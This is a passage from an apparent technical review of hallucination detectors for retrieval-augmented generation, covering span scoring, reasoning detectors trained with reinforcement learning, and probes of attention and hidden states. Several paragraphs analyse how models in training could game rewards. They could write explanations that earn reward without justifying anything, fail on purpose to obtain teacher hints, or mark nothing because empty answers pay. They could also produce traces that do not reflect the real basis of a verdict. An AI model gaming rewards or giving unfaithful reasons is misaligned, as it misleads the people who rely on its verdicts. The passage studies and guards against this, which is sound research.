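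The other way is to create training data in each language, as Rykov and colleagues did with PsiloQA. They fine-tuned mmBERT-base, a multilingual encoder, on all 14 languages, and it had the highest IoU in 12 of them. Training one model on all the languages also worked better than training a separate model for each, except in English. The gain was especially large in German, the language with the fewest examples, where IoU rose from 40% to 55%.

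Suitable training data mattered more than a multilingual encoder. LettuceDetect's base version, trained on RAGTruth, had an IoU of 17% on Hindi. The same encoder, ModernBERT, reached 54% when trained on PsiloQA, and replacing it with mmBERT raised that to 61%. Part of the gain from PsiloQA may come from learning how GPT-4o, which labelled the dataset, marks spans.

### Where an error begins and ends

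Some errors have several reasonable boundaries. In a RAGTruth example, the source states that the third quartile separates the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%, but the response describes it as splitting off "the highest 75%". Annotators marked "highest 75%", though changing either "highest" to "lowest" or "75%" to "25%" would correct the sentence. A detector that marks only "75%" finds the error and gives the editor enough to fix it, but its span-F1 is 0.43.

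Annotators can disagree with themselves in the same way. One response stated that a business "has a small parking lot with limited street parking", although the business's record listed neither. RAGTruth marks this error with three overlapping spans: the whole phrase, "parking lot" and "street parking". Verdha merged them into one span before translation. A detector that marks only the false parts, "parking lot" and "street parking", scores 0.66 against the merged span.

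The boundary of an error is not always obvious, even when the error was injected and the altered characters are known. Kovács and colleagues reviewed 2,038 code-based test examples with injected errors and tightened 235 boundaries.

**Small differences can sharply lower the F1 of short spans.** Dong and colleagues warn that a deviation of one token can reduce a span's F1 from 1.0 to 0.2. For example, this happens if the annotated error is the single digit in "7 million" and the detector marks both words. The spans overlap by one character and their lengths add up to ten, so F1 is 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Pooling characters over a whole test set limits the effect on the final score.

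Marking a whole sentence for one wrong number is a more serious fault, because it doesn't show the reader that the number is the error. In Verdha's demonstration, the source gives France's population as 67 million and the answer gives 69 million. The German detector marks the entire sentence. Verdha's comparison prompt for GPT-4.1-mini contains a single worked example, which also marks the entire sentence. That may be one reason why GPT-4.1-mini's span precision was only 13%, with a recall of 75%.

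Other errors cannot be marked as one continuous span. If the engineers accepted the council's offer and the response is "The engineers turned the council's offer down", the wrong words are "turned" and "down", and smoothing would also mark the correct phrase between them. The earlier summary of the bridge notice dropped the condition about high winds, but it contains no wrong words. A detector can mark "will close", but those words come straight from the notice.

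Unsupported words are hardest to mark when every phrase appears in the source but the response connects them wrongly. For example, a response might say "The Forth Bridge opened in 1964 and the Forth Road Bridge in 1890" when the source gives the years the other way round. Swapping either the years or the names would correct the sentence, so an annotator could mark either pair, and a detector that marked the other pair would score zero. Marking the whole sentence would be safer but would not explain the mistake. A note saying that the years are swapped would be more useful than any marked span.

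### What the marks are good for

Marking the unsupported span lets software correct an answer without replacing all of it. If a detector marks "a World Heritage Site", software can delete the phrase and keep the rest. With only a single low score for the whole answer, software has to block the answer, show it with a warning or generate a new one, which may contain new errors. The wrong year, "1964", has to be replaced rather than deleted, and LettuceDetect does not return the passage that gives the right one.

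An auditor also needs that passage to check why the detector marked the words. Yu and colleagues' detector attaches source sentences to each contradiction it reports. When it correctly detected a contradiction on RAGTruth-Enhance, the attached sentences had a precision of 51% and a recall of 59% against the evidence that reviewers had marked, so an auditor would often still have to go back to the source.

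Marking unsupported words could help reviewers most, since they can go straight to the marked words. Parchiev and colleagues' web interface highlights suspect spans and shows a risk score for each. Belyi and colleagues argue that spans are more informative for users than a verdict on the whole response, which is plausible, but they did not test it with users. The detection scores in this section measure how well detectors reproduce annotators' marks, and a detector could score well without making review faster or more accurate.

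The best indirect evidence comes from Peisakhovsky and colleagues, who used GPT-4o's suggestions to find many errors that annotators had missed. But the suggestions were written descriptions, not highlights, and the study had no comparison group.

Highlights could also make reviewers miss errors. Dong and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people trust a detector too much and overlook what it misses. LettuceDetect found only 14% of the unsupported characters on RAGTruth++, so a reviewer who checked only the highlighted words would miss most of the unsupported text. A proper test would give people the same responses with highlights, with a single score or with neither, and count the errors they missed inside and outside the words the detector marked.

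## Detectors that reason before they judge

An encoder marks words without explaining why, so an editor who sees "1964" highlighted has to search the source to find out what is wrong. A reason-based detector is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. It restates each claim in the response, looks for evidence in the source and compares the two, then gives a verdict or lists the unsupported spans. Researchers call this written reasoning a trace. Reviewers can check the trace, and it may also make the verdict more accurate, because the model can use what it has already written about each claim.

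### One trace in full

Take the faulty answer "The Forth Bridge, a World Heritage Site, opened in 1964 and carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife", and suppose the detector has both retrieved passages, including the one about the road bridge. A good trace would look like this:

> Claim 1: The Forth Bridge is a World Heritage Site. Evidence: none. Neither the passage on the railway bridge nor the one on the road bridge mentions heritage status. Result: not mentioned.
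>
> Claim 2: The Forth Bridge opened in 1964. Evidence: "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." The source gives 1964 as the opening year of the Forth Road Bridge, a different bridge. Result: contradicted.
>
> Claim 3: The Forth Bridge carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife. Evidence: "It carries the railway between Edinburgh and Fife." "It" refers to the Forth Bridge, named in the previous sentence. Result: supported.
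>
> Verdict: not supported. Unsupported spans: "a World Heritage Site", "1964".

The comparison under claim 2 matters most, because a detector that only searched the source for "1964" would find it and might accept the date.

### Prompted judges

The simplest reasoning-based detector is a general model prompted to reason before judging. Whoever writes the prompt controls little else, since the model determines which claims to check and how.

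Three studies compare the same models with and without reasoning. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) is a span-level benchmark covering several kinds of task. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 in both modes on 12 sets of claims. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two older Qwen models on RAGTruth.

| Model | Study and measure | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
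|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | SHAM-Bench, span-F1 | 42.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | SHAM-Bench, span-F1 | 29.8% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Si and colleagues, average score | 76.8 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Su and colleagues, span-F1 | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Su and colleagues, span-F1 | 29.4% | 27.3% |

Reasoning helped the models trained to reason, but not the two Qwen2.5 models, which are ordinary chat models. Asking a model to "think step by step" is therefore not enough by itself.

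Much of the benefit can come from fewer false alarms. On clean responses in *SHAM-Bench*, Qwen3-4B averaged 13% without reasoning and 67% with reasoning, because without it the model often marked correct text as hallucinated. The gains also vary by task. GPT-5-mini improved by 21 points on texts written from structured data but by only two on summaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 18 points on summaries of media interviews and almost nothing on one of the fact-checking sets. A separate reasoning phase does not guarantee a better judge. In Si and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1, which has no such phase, averaged 83.0, slightly more than the reasoning model o3 at 82.1.

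Su and colleagues also sampled up to 100 answers from their models for each response and kept the answer closest to the annotators' marks. Reasoning made little difference with a single answer, but its advantage grew as they sampled more. They conclude that the models can find the right spans by reasoning but seldom do. Part of the effect could come from variety, because the best of many different guesses tends to beat the best of many similar ones. Picking the best answer requires the correct labels, which are available during training but not when the detector is in use.

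### A fixed procedure

A prompt can also prescribe the steps. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) instruct a model to split a claim into smaller ones, look for evidence for or against each, label each as supported, contradicted or neutral, and accept the whole claim only if every part is supported. One example is the claim that charity can be wrong when people give with the wrong intentions or when it perpetuates dependency. The source supports the part about dependency but does not mention intentions, so the whole claim fails.

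They tested the instructions on eight models from 2024 and 2025, four of them trained to reason. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a prompt that only asked whether the claim was consistent with the source.

| | Fact checking | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four standard models | +4.9 | +3.2 | −2.3 |
| Four reasoning models | +5.2 | +1.4 | +4.7 |

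Eliav and colleagues note that reasoning models gained about twice as much overall as standard models, and suggest this is because they follow structured instructions better. That advantage comes entirely from the summaries. With the plain prompt, two of the reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, scored only 70% and 71% on summaries, while every standard model scored at least 77%. The larger gain may therefore reflect those two models' low starting scores more than a general strength of reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the test, gained only one point on average.

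Almost all the accuracies are multiples of 0.2, which implies about 500 examples per dataset. A change of two or three points for one model could therefore be chance, but the average over all models is more reliable. An alternative prompt that told the model to write questions about the claim and answer them from both texts also beat the plain prompt, so any sensible checklist may provide some of the benefit.

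In *CLATTER*, one model carries out all the steps in a single trace, so it can skip a step or ignore its own labels. Yu and colleagues' detector gives tighter control by running the steps separately and combining the labels by rule. But its check against the full source uses the results from the smaller chunks as guidance, so an early mistake could still affect the final label.

### Training on traces and preferences

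Training can teach a small model to reason about sources without long instructions. Lynx was an early detector that wrote its reasoning before its verdict. Patronus AI released it in 2024 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lynx outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, both of which are now old.

Bergeron and colleagues trained HalluGuard, which has four billion parameters, on pairs of answers, one to imitate and one to avoid. They started with 86,024 web documents, which Llama-3.3-70B rewrote in 18 styles, such as reports and dialogues. The same model then wrote one claim per document. Half the claims were supported by the document, and the rest either contradicted it or added to it. Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B each judged every claim and justified the verdict. The researchers used the larger model's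 answer as the one to imitate, and kept a pair only if that answer's verdict matched the label and two other models also preferred it. This left 75,360 pairs.

The training method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), combines imitation with comparison:

loss = −log P(preferred) − λ log σ(log(odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)))

Here P is the model's average probability per token for an answer, odds are P/(1 − P), σ is the logistic function, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term makes the preferred answer more probable, and the second widens the gap between the two answers.

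On LLM-AggreFact, HalluGuard's balanced accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 73.8% for the same small model before training. Nearly all of the net gain came from two of the eleven datasets, and on RAGTruth the improvement was only 0.3 points. One likely reason for the small gain is that the rejected answers used in training, which came from Qwen3-0.6B, were too poor for the model to learn much from them. Qwen3-0.6B had a balanced accuracy of 35%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably often failed to produce a usable verdict. A model can learn to avoid such answers without getting better at detecting subtle errors, such as a change from "may" to "will".

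Si and colleagues put more effort into selecting good explanations for FaithLens, which has eight billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a trace, a short explanation and a verdict for claims from public datasets, and each example then had to pass three filters:

- The verdict had to match the dataset's label.
- The explanation had to make the correct label more probable for the model they were about to train, compared with the trace alone.
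- The example had to be useful for varied cases. Si and colleagues picked a set of typical examples from different clusters, and kept a new example only if showing it to the model made the correct label more probable for at least half of them.

After FaithLens had learned from these examples, Si and colleagues trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and software rewards the good ones. Each answer could earn one point for the right verdict, one for the right format and one for a helpful explanation. To test helpfulness, they gave the source, the claim and the explanation to a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had not been trained for this task. The explanation earned the point if that model reached the correct verdict.

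This is a clever way to score free text automatically, but an explanation can easily earn the reward without justifying the verdict. If it only states that "the source does not support this claim", the weaker model could copy that verdict. On easy claims, the weaker model might be right whatever the explanation contained.

### A reward for finding the right spans

FaithLens judges one claim at a time, and a correct verdict earns full marks wherever the error lies. Su and colleagues instead rewarded their detector, RL4HS, for marking the right characters in the whole response. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same input and learns from how they compare. If answer *i* earns reward *Rᵢ*, its advantage is

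Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If ρ is the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, each update tries to increase

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip keeps ρ close to 1 in this formula, so that the model gains nothing by changing too much in one update.

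The reward is the span-F1 for that response. When the response has no labelled hallucinations and the detector marks nothing, precision and recall are undefined, so Su and colleagues set the reward to 1. If there are spans in only the labels or only the detector's output, the reward is 0.

This rule seems fair, but it pays a model to mark nothing. On a clean response, an empty answer is trivial to write and earns the maximum. On a faulty one, even a model that notices the error usually earns only part of the reward, because its boundaries differ from the annotators'. Suppose a model thinks that a response is faulty with probability *p*, and expects a span-F1 of *f* if it marks an error that is really there. Marking earns *pf* on average and an empty answer earns 1 − *p*, so marking pays only if

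p > 1 / (1 + f)

With *f* = 0.5, the model should stay silent unless it is at least 67% sure that there is an error.

The same bias appears in the advantages. For example, a detector might give eight answers for a clean response and eight for a faulty one, with four empty answers in each set. For the clean response, the empty answers get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. For the faulty one, the empty answers get 0 and the others get 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The average advantages are as follows.

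| Answers | Clean response | Faulty response | Both | Both, with the clean response's advantages halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +1.00 | −0.69 | +0.16 | −0.09 |
| With marks | −1.00 | +0.69 | −0.16 | +0.09 |

Overall, training pushes the model towards empty answers, even when half of the responses contain an error. RAGTruth has more clean responses than faulty ones, which strengthens this effect. Su and colleagues saw the effect during training, as precision stayed high while recall gradually fell.

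A smaller reward for a correct empty answer would not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the empty answers to the clean response earned 0.5 instead of 1, the standard deviation would halve too, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Su and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages by 0.5 whenever the response is clean, which they call class-aware policy optimisation (CAPO). The last column of the table shows that, with this change, training in the invented example favours marking.

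With a seven-billion-parameter model, CAPO raised recall on RAGTruth from 47.3% to 51.2% but lowered precision from 64.9% to 62.9%. Average span-F1 over the three tasks rose from 54.2% to 55.9%, compared with 50.1% for supervised training on the same annotations without reasoning. Su and colleagues also tried removing the division and shrinking the reward for correct empty answers, and the best version reached 54.7%.

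A span reward also requires precise labels. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), a small model writes faulty responses to train the detector, but that model cannot reliably mark where its errors are. Training therefore rewards the detector only for a correct yes-or-no verdict, even when its reasoning is wrong.

### SOPO: hints from a teacher

With GRPO, a model also learns nothing from a response if all the model's answers earn zero, because no answer is better than the rest. Dong and colleagues designed SOPO (October 2026) for such hard cases. Their student, a Qwen3 reasoning model with four billion parameters, first learns from traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for about 5,000 RAGTruth examples. It then trains on 10,000 more with help from an 80-billion-parameter teacher.

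During practice, the student writes a trace and a list of spans. If its span-F1 is below 0.6, the teacher responds 60% of the time with a short hint, and the student tries again, up to six attempts in all. The teacher has the right answer but is instructed not to reveal it. It identifies the first faulty step in the trace and asks a question about it. In the Forth Bridge example, the teacher might point out that the step about the date relies on the wrong sentence, then ask, "Which bridge does the passage with 1964 describe?"

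A student could exploit this by failing on purpose to get a hint. SOPO therefore averages the reward over all *k* attempts, so that an early failure lowers the total, and then reduces it for each extra attempt:

scaled reward = max(0, 1 − 0.2(k − 1)) × average reward

A student that scores 0.2, receives a hint and then scores 0.8 has an average score of 0.5 and a scaled reward of 0.40. One that scores 0.5 on its only attempt gets the full 0.50, and one that needs all six attempts gets 0.

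Dong and colleagues apply this penalty before GRPO computes the advantages, so that each group's advantages still average zero. They criticise CAPO for scaling the advantages afterwards, but this objection seems mistaken. All answers in a group concern the same response, so CAPO multiplies their advantages by the same number, and the average remains zero.

After training, the student works alone and answers once. These are the results on RAGTruth's original labels, in per cent:

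| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 | 84.8 |
| CAPO, same student | 62.2 | 58.7 | 60.4 | 83.9 |
| Plain GRPO, same student | 66.4 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 84.0 |
| Supervised training only | 57.5 | 59.9 | 58.7 | 84.7 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 79.2 |
| o3 | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 | – |
| GPT-5 | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 | – |

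These results also show the bias towards flagging nothing. Plain GRPO raised span precision by nine points over supervised training but lowered recall by five. SOPO kept the higher precision and recovered the lost recall.

Reinforcement learning made the detector better at locating errors within a response, but hardly changed how well it recognised that a response was faulty. In judging whole responses, the detector did as well with supervised training alone as with SOPO, and it caught more of the faulty ones (86% against 82%), so a team that only needs to block bad responses could skip reinforcement learning.

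The improvement in span-F1 is probably real. When Dong and colleagues ran each finished model ten times, SOPO averaged 63.3% and plain GRPO 59.5%, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 6.6 points for the difference. However, they trained each model only once, so the interval does not account for variation between training runs. On questions, LettuceDetect-large, which does not reason, had a slightly higher span-F1 than SOPO (64.4% compared with 63.9%).

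Span-F1 varied with the style of hint: 63.3% with full hints, 62.3% with questions alone and 60.8% with brief instructions such as "check the numbers again". Criticism without a question gave 59.5%, slightly worse than no teacher. Hints that gave away facts from the answer raised rewards early in training but led to a final span-F1 of 61.7%, probably because the student came to depend on them.

SOPO also shortened the traces. Its average output on the test was 751 tokens, compared with 1,250 for plain GRPO, and its average response time was about a quarter of a second instead of half a second. Training required 19% more computation.

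### A trained detector or a strong general model

A four-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5 by 20 points on RAGTruth, but the comparison favours trained detectors in several ways.

The labels are the main problem with this comparison. SOPO was trained and tested on labels from the same RAGTruth annotators, who missed many errors. Some of the text that GPT-5 marked and the annotators did not is probably hallucinated. LettuceDetect's precision rose sharply when it was measured against Yu and colleagues' rechecked labels, and GPT-5's might rise too. It would have to rise a long way, because for every character GPT-5 marked that the annotators had also marked, it marked more than two that they had not.

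The prompts may also have been too vague. Dong and colleagues prompt their own detector to decide whether a text "contains hallucinations", without explaining whether true statements that are not in the source count or how narrowly to mark an error. A trained model learns these conventions from thousands of examples, but GPT-5 would have had to guess them if it received a similar prompt. A good prompt would state the conventions and include a few marked examples.

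Tests on unfamiliar data are fairer. Dong and colleagues ran SOPO on LLM-AggreFact without its RAGTruth part, and Bergeron and colleagues list scores for other detectors on the same ten datasets. The averages for balanced accuracy are:

| Detector | How it works | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | Trained, no trace | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model with a prompt | 76.7% |
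| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model with a prompt | 76.3% |
| SOPO, 4 billion | Trained to reason | 75.9% |
| HalluGuard, 4 billion | Trained to reason | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | General model with a prompt | 72.8% |

Training mostly helps HalluGuard, a small model, catch up with the larger Qwen3-32B, which wrote the answers HalluGuard learned to imitate and still performs better. MiniCheck, which gives no reasons, scores slightly higher than both, but its results vary a lot between studies. Eliav and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56% on a set of long answers, whereas Bergeron and colleagues list a balanced accuracy of 87% for the seven-billion-parameter version. Different versions and samples may explain the gap, but it is still worth testing the exact version on your own data before choosing a detector.

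The best evidence for training a detector comes from FaithLens, which Si and colleagues report outperformed o3 and GPT-5.2 on average across eleven datasets from LLM-AggreFact and one other. However, Chen and colleagues found that a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat a fine-tuned detector on TRIVIA+, though it lost to that detector on RAGTruth's questions.

All of these general models are old. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August, and Dong and colleagues reused the scores that Su and colleagues had published for both. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. In one of the few tests of a 2026 model, Parchiev and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had a span-F1 of 72% on the English part of PsiloQA without training on it. SOPO, which had not been trained on PsiloQA either, scored 73.9% in Dong and colleagues' test. That is a lead of only about two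 points over a small general model, and the two studies may not have scored answers in the same way.

A current general model with a careful prompt is therefore a sensible first choice for deciding whether a source supports a claim. A trained detector makes more sense for a team that has examples labelled according to its own rules and needs to find the exact spans that are unsupported. It also suits organisations that cannot send documents to an outside company. Bergeron and colleagues kept HalluGuard small so that firms could run it on their own computers.

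### Whether the written reason produced the verdict

A detector's reasoning trace may be a plausible justification for a verdict the model reached in some other way. Accuracy scores cannot rule this out, because they assess only the verdict or the flagged spans.

Su and colleagues give an example in which this may have happened. A generator described a restaurant from its business record and claimed that it offered catering, which the record does not mention. Before training, the detector copied "catering services" into its own list of facts from the record and found no error. After training, it marked the right phrase, but its trace only describes the claim as inconsistent, possibly because of a typo or misinterpretation, and does not mention that the record has no entry for catering. In the same trace, the detector accepts the restaurant's "cozy atmosphere" as matching the data, although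 the record lists the ambience only as classy and casual.

Su and colleagues describe this reasoning as "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded", and summarise it as a check against a record that does not list catering. The missing entry is a good reason to mark the phrase, but that reason does not appear in the trace. The detector may have learned that claims about catering are often wrong in RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions. One example cannot show how common such traces are, but the reward depended only on the spans, so it did not encourage good explanations.

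A reason can also be accurate without having produced the verdict, so researchers need to test separately whether it is accurate and whether it produced the verdict. Eliav and colleagues had people grade the reasoning traces. The graders checked whether the smaller claims covered everything in the original and added nothing to it, whether the model had found the right evidence and labelled each part correctly, and whether the verdict followed from those labels. Reasoning models were much more accurate at finding evidence and assigning labels with the *CLATTER* instructions than without them. This is good evidence that a fixed procedure improves the explanations as well as the verdicts.

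FaithLens's tests instead measure whether an explanation helps a model reach the right answer. For the training examples, Si and colleagues established a causal link of a kind by keeping only explanations that made the correct label more probable. But a good argument would pass that test even if it had played no part in the original verdict.

Comparisons of prompted judges with and without reasoning show that writing a trace can change the verdict, but not which part of the trace mattered. A more direct test would alter one step, for instance by changing the quoted year from 1890 to 1964, and let the detector continue from there. If it still called the date contradicted, the quoted evidence would not have determined the verdict.

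Dong and colleagues' experiment with ready-made traces also suggests that being able to explain an error convincingly is different from being able to find one. They gave the 80-billion-parameter teacher the correct spans for 10,000 examples and had it write reasoning that led to them. A student trained to imitate these traces had a span-F1 of 50.1%, 13 points below SOPO, while supervised training on traces written by Gemini gave 58.7%. The teacher already knew where each error was, so its traces may have justified the answer without showing how to search for it.

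Fixed rules like those in Yu and colleagues' detector derive the verdict from the labels on individual claims, which guarantees that the verdict follows from those labels. However, the model still assigns each label, and its reason for choosing it could be wrong.

A reviewer can quickly check a detector's reason for flagging a contradiction. Software can confirm that a quote such as "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890" appears in the source, and the reviewer can compare it with the response. When the detector flags an unsupported addition, it has no source text to quote. The reviewer can easily confirm "Neither passage mentions heritage status" by reading two short passages, but with a hundred pages, they have to trust the detector or search every page.

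## Detectors that read the generator's internal signals

The detectors described so far read only text. Others read the numbers a generator computes as it writes, some of which may show whether a word came from the source or from training. These detectors can run while the generator is still writing, so software can stop a response or choose another continuation before anyone sees it.

A language model keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, with each head dividing a total weight of 1 among those tokens. Then a feed-forward network adjusts the hidden state without using other tokens. Researchers think these networks store much of what the model learned in training. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden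 state into a probability for every possible next token.

### Attention to the context

A generator that copies a fact from its source has to attend to the source. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Lookback Lens*. For every head and every new token, they calculate

lookback ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

where A(context) is the average attention weight on a context token and A(new) is the average weight on a token the generator has already written. Suppose the context has 40 tokens, the answer so far has 10, and a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the context. Both averages are 0.02, so the ratio is 0.5. Using averages stops a long context from raising the ratio merely because it has more tokens.

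Llama-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 ratios per token. The detector averages each ratio over a stretch of text and combines the averages, *v*, in a logistic regression:

P(supported) = σ(w · v + b)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Chuang and colleagues used the model's own news summaries and answers to questions as data, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported spans. They compared the detector based on the ratios with a classifier that uses hidden states from the 28th layer. The table shows AUROC for detectors trained on answers to questions.

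| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, spans marked in advance | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Summaries, spans marked in advance | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Questions, eight-token windows | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries, eight-token windows | 0.661 | 0.577 |

The rows with eight-token windows are more realistic, because a detector in use is not told where an error begins and ends. In that setting, the hidden-state classifier was excellent on the task it was trained on and close to chance on the other task. Hidden states carry a lot of information about the words themselves, so a classifier can easily learn features specific to one task. The lookback ratios transferred better, but their score of 0.661 is still weak.

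A generator can also attend to the source and still use it incorrectly. In the faulty answer about the Forth Bridge, the generator took "1964" from the passage about the road bridge. Its attention heads may have attended strongly to the context as it copied the wrong year.

### Memory against context

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) designed *ReDeEP* to measure the influence of the source and the influence of training separately. For each attention head, it takes the 10% of context tokens with the most attention and averages their final hidden states to get a vector *e*. It then compares *e* with the final hidden state *x* of the new token:

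context score = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

This is the cosine similarity, which is high when the new token has a similar meaning to the material that the head attended to.

For each feed-forward network, ReDeEP converts the hidden state into next-token probabilities twice, before the network acts (*P*) and afterwards (*Q*). The knowledge score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them:

knowledge score = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

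KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × ln(P/M) over all tokens. The score is 0 if the network changes nothing, and it cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). If the network moves the probability of "1890" from 0.6 to 0.2 and that of "1964" from 0.4 to 0.8, the score is 0.086.

The final score for a token adds up the knowledge scores and subtracts the context scores:

hallucination score = α × Σ knowledge scores − β × Σ context scores

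The sums cover only the networks and heads whose scores were most closely related to hallucination in the training data. α and β are positive weights. ReDeEP averages the result over the response. A second version compares chunks of text instead of single tokens and usually works better.

"Knowledge score" is a loose name for the divergence, which measures only how far a network changed the prediction. It would still be 0.086 if the network had corrected "1964" to "1890". The case for using the score is therefore mainly empirical. Sun and colleagues found that later feed-forward networks in Llama-2-7B changed the predictions more in hallucinated responses than in truthful ones. The context score was higher in truthful responses for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. When they disrupted the relevant heads or amplified the relevant networks, the model's predictions on truthful responses changed more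 than when they did the same to other heads or networks.

ReDeEP concluded that the generator more often lost information after its attention heads had attended to it than failed to attend to it. If so, a detector that measures only where attention goes will miss many errors. But ReDeEP's advantage on RAGTruth was small. Its AUROC was 0.746 with the 7B model, compared with 0.729 for the best rival detector, and 0.824 with the 13B model, compared with 0.809.

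*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two scores, using Qwen3-0.6b, a very small model, and questions about company finances. It splits each response into sentences and, for each attention head, finds the context sentence that received the most attention and measures how similar it is to the response sentence. The model has 448 heads and 28 feed-forward networks, so each response sentence has 476 scores, which a trained classifier takes as input.

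Sun and colleagues found that the most informative heads in Llama tended to be "copying heads", which carry information from one token to another. Tan and colleagues did not find this pattern in Qwen, so they used scores from every head and used the training data to select which ones to keep. The mechanism Sun and colleagues described may therefore differ between models.

### Removing the context

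Another way to test whether a sentence depends on its source is to take the source away. A model reads the same finished answer twice, once with the source and once without. If the source supports a sentence, removing it should make the sentence less probable. Bouke measures this for each sentence as

gap = mean over tokens of [log p(token with the source) − log p(token without it)]

and flags sentences with a small gap. The model that calculates the probabilities, called the scorer, does not have to be the generator.

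The probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose the two passages about the Forth bridges come with a third, which says the visitor centre closes at four. Each probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in a sentence, so the gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two columns.

| Sentence | Status | With the source | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visitor centre closes at four. | Supported | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.08 |
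| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Supported | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| The Forth Bridge is a World Heritage Site. | Unsupported | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1964. | Contradicted | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector classifies the visitor centre and the World Heritage claim correctly but gets both opening dates wrong. The gap measures how much the source adds to the scorer's prediction. The detector flags "1890", although the source states it, because the scorer can already predict this well-known date without the source. It passes "1964" because that year appears in the source next to a similar name, which makes it more probable.

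Bouke tested six scorers with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, the gap had an AUROC between 0.717 and 0.745, while perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is with the source present, reached at most 0.666. On RAGBench, a set of short factual answers, the gap's AUROC was 0.603. Bouke attributes this lower score to scorers answering from memory, as in the example. That is plausible, but truncation may also have contributed, because RAGBench had the longest contexts and Bouke had to cut off part of the source in about a quarter of cases.

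This approach detects obvious contradictions about as well as unsupported additions, despite the "1964" example. A version that also used perplexity, sentence length and the removal of single passages had an AUROC of 0.777 on obvious contradictions and 0.770 on unsupported additions.

Removing one passage at a time can also help a reviewer find the evidence for a sentence. For each sentence, Bouke's detector returns the passage whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and judged that this passage fully supported 58% of them and at least partly supported 82.5%. The method works poorly when two passages give the same fact, because removing only one hardly changes the probability. The drop can also be small for each passage when the evidence is split between them.

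With the smallest scorer, the gap needs about 1/47 as much computation as a 14-billion-parameter judge. MiniCheck needs only about 1.7 times as much computation as the gap and is far more accurate on RAGTruth. The gap's main advantage is that it needs labelled data only to choose a threshold.

*CORTEX* compares hidden states instead of probabilities. An open model reads the question and answer with and without the documents, and the detector subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other for each answer token *i*:

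Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents)

This difference alone can be misleading when a claim follows from an earlier part of the answer. If an answer reads "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. Its centenary was in 1990", the first sentence is present in both readings. Removing the documents may therefore hardly affect the hidden state for "1990", even though the documents indirectly support it. To allow for this, the detector calculates a second quantity,

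cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over earlier answer tokens j

where αᵢⱼ is the attention that token *i* pays to token *j*. The sum estimates how much of the documents' influence reached the token through earlier words. A small neural network, trained on labelled tokens, receives both Δhᵢ and cᵢ and estimates the probability that the token is unsupported.

On RAGTruth's questions, with Qwen3-8B as the reading model, Δh alone had an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.473, compared with about 0.05 for a chance-level baseline. Adding cᵢ raised this to 0.534, and smoothing the scores of neighbouring tokens raised it to 0.594. The best competing method, which processes the answer only with the documents, reached 0.458.

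The advantage was smaller for whole answers. On HalluRAG, a GPT-4o-labelled set of questions about Wikipedia passages, a rival detector had a higher AUROC with each of the three reading models. Comparing two readings seems to help most with locating an error.

### Probes and uncertainty scores

A probe reads hidden states directly, without a theory of what they should contain. In its simplest form, it is a logistic regression:

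P(unsupported) = σ(w · h + b)

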